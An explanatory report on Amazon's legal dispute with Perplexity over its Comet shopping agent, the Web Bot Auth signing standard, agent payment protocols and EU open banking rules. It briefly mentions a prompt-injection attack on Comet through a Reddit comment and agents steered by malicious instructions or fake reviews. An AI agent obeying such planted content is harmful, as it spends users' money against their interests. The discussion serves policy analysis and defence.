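Kaba's letter cites security reports about Comet, and Brave's attack through a Reddit comment shows that the risk is real. Identifying the agent wouldn't prevent such an attack, but it would let Amazon trace a suspicious order to a particular agent or block a version with a known flaw.

Kaba also argues that Comet gives customers a worse experience. For example, it may not pick the best price or delivery method, and it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery that is already on its way. Customers could decide for themselves whether the convenience makes up for this. Amazon has a better argument about mistakes, because it may have to handle the return when an agent orders the wrong kettle, even though it had no say in which agent the customer used.

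Perplexity thinks Amazon's real concern is money. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, it told the district court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" and can't be persuaded to buy more. Amazon instead cites the value of its personalised pages. Its motive is hard to judge from outside, because a shop can sincerely believe that its recommendations help customers and also want to keep the advertising income.

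Server load matters less in this case than in disputes about crawlers. The costs in Kaba's letter come from tracking and blocking Comet, not from serving pages to it. An agent that places one order may need no more pages than a person would, though one that compares two hundred kettles could need many more.

Other organisations joined the appeal because its outcome could affect them. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued that news organisations need to control access to their content to stay in business. On the other side, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supported EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute at Columbia University also filed a brief for Perplexity (ACLU, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026), urging the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation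 of the computer-access laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

Goldman sees no easy answer, because sites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need. If a site could make any tool unlawful just by naming it in its terms, people might have to check the rules of every site before they visited. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* makes a related objection to Amazon's original suit, arguing that Congress didn't design the CFAA for what are really breaches of contract.

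The case for user choice is stronger where people can't go elsewhere. If a shop's website blocks a customer's agent, the customer can buy a kettle from another shop, but only one government can issue their birth certificate.

### Signed requests

An agent can put its name in each request, but any other program can use the same name. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that makes the name checkable. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. It works like this:

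1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the name of the site it is visiting.
3. A field called `Signature-Agent` tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the key, checks the signature, and decides whether to serve the page.

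IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the field and the key directory's format and address. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), sets out a standard way for the agent's operator to describe itself.

A valid signature proves that a request came from someone who holds the key, but not that a user asked for the purchase or that the agent wasn't following malicious instructions in a review. A signature also doesn't give the agent permission to do anything. If Comet signed its requests, Amazon would have the identification it demanded and could use it to block them all.

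Signing suits agents that run on the provider's own servers. A company can't safely put the same private key in a browser on millions of home computers, because somebody would extract it. The company would have to sign the requests on its servers or issue separate keys. A site that admits only agents it recognises could also shut out a small developer's new agent, even if its signature is valid.

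The standard was still a draft in September 2026. In August, the working group's version had replaced an earlier proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The group originally aimed to submit the specifications by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog.

According to the same post, Cloudflare already checks these signatures for the sites it protects. The post gives a recommended lifetime of about a minute for each signature, which limits how long a copied one stays useful. It also lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of the companion draft. Cloudflare's support makes the method available to many sites, but that doesn't show how many of them admit signed agents.

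### Shopping and payment protocols

A shop that wants to sell to agents needs more than their names. It has to exchange prices, addresses and payment details with them, and it needs evidence that the customer agreed to pay. Several companies have published formats for this:

| Protocol | Who launched it | What an agent can do | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Check out from inside an AI application | A payment token limited to one shop and a maximum amount |
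| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, September 2025 | Pay | Signed records of what the user approved |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, October 2025 | Browse and pay at participating shops | A signature from an agent that Visa has approved |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and large retailers, January 2026 | Find products, check out, follow up on orders | Payment details, and access to the customer's account if the shop requires it |

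Visa's protocol uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth, and a shop can combine the Universal Commerce Protocol with AP2.

AP2 deals most directly with mistakes. If the user is present, they approve a specific basket, such as one kettle at $40, and their device signs a record of it. To let the agent buy later without them, they sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy a kettle with good reviews for no more than $40. If a $90 kettle arrives, the shop and the payment company can compare the order with the record. But if a fake review steers the agent to a bad kettle for $38, the purchase is within the limits and the record won't help.

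There is little evidence about how much people use these protocols. AP2 had more than 60 supporting companies at launch, and OpenAI's checkout started with Etsy sellers in the United States, but neither fact shows how many purchases agents complete. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that few merchants announced support for the Universal Commerce Protocol.

All these protocols work only if the shop agrees to take part. Amazon could use them to admit agents on its own terms, much as its spokesperson said food delivery apps should work with restaurants. But they don't help a customer who wants to use an agent that Amazon has refused.

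### Open banking in Europe

European banks had a similar dispute with financial app companies in the 2010s. A budgeting app would ask for a customer's online banking password, log in as the customer and copy the transactions from the page, a practice called screen scraping. Banks objected that they couldn't tell the app from the customer and that the app had access to far more data than it needed. The companies replied that customers had chosen to use their apps and that the banks didn't want competition.

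The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, required banks to let licensed companies read account data and start payments at a customer's request. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, set the technical rules. A bank could build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or let the companies use the same web interface as its customers. In both cases, the companies had to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate.

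The Regulation also let companies fall back on a bank's customer interface when its API failed. If five requests in a row got no answer within 30 seconds, for example, companies could presume that the API was down and use the customer interface until the bank restored the API. They still had to identify themselves, take only the data their service needed, and log what they accessed.

A bank did not have to maintain the fallback if its national regulator was satisfied with its API. Among other conditions, companies had to have used the API widely for at least three months, and the bank had to fix problems without undue delay. This gave banks a reason to build good APIs, which spared them the cost and risk of letting outsiders into the customer interface.

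Some banks' APIs still made customers authenticate more often than necessary or type in their account number by hand, which can be so awkward that customers give up. In June 2020, the European Banking Authority specified which practices counted as illegal obstacles, including these two.

The European Commission proposed new payment rules in June 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments reached a provisional agreement on them in November 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, nearly every bank would have to offer a dedicated interface but would no longer have to keep a permanent fallback. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard where they can see which companies have access and withdraw that access.

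If the API went down, the bank would have to offer an effective alternative quickly, such as the customer interface. If the bank didn't, a company could ask the regulator for permission to use that interface in the meantime. The proposal also lists prohibited obstacles, and this list matters more once companies can't freely switch to the customer interface.

Open banking law requires banks to give access to outside companies, but only if they are licensed. Amazon has no such duty, so it can turn away an agent without offering it an API instead. A general-purpose agent whose developer has no licence can't use the banks' dedicated interfaces, even if the customer has asked it to check their balance.
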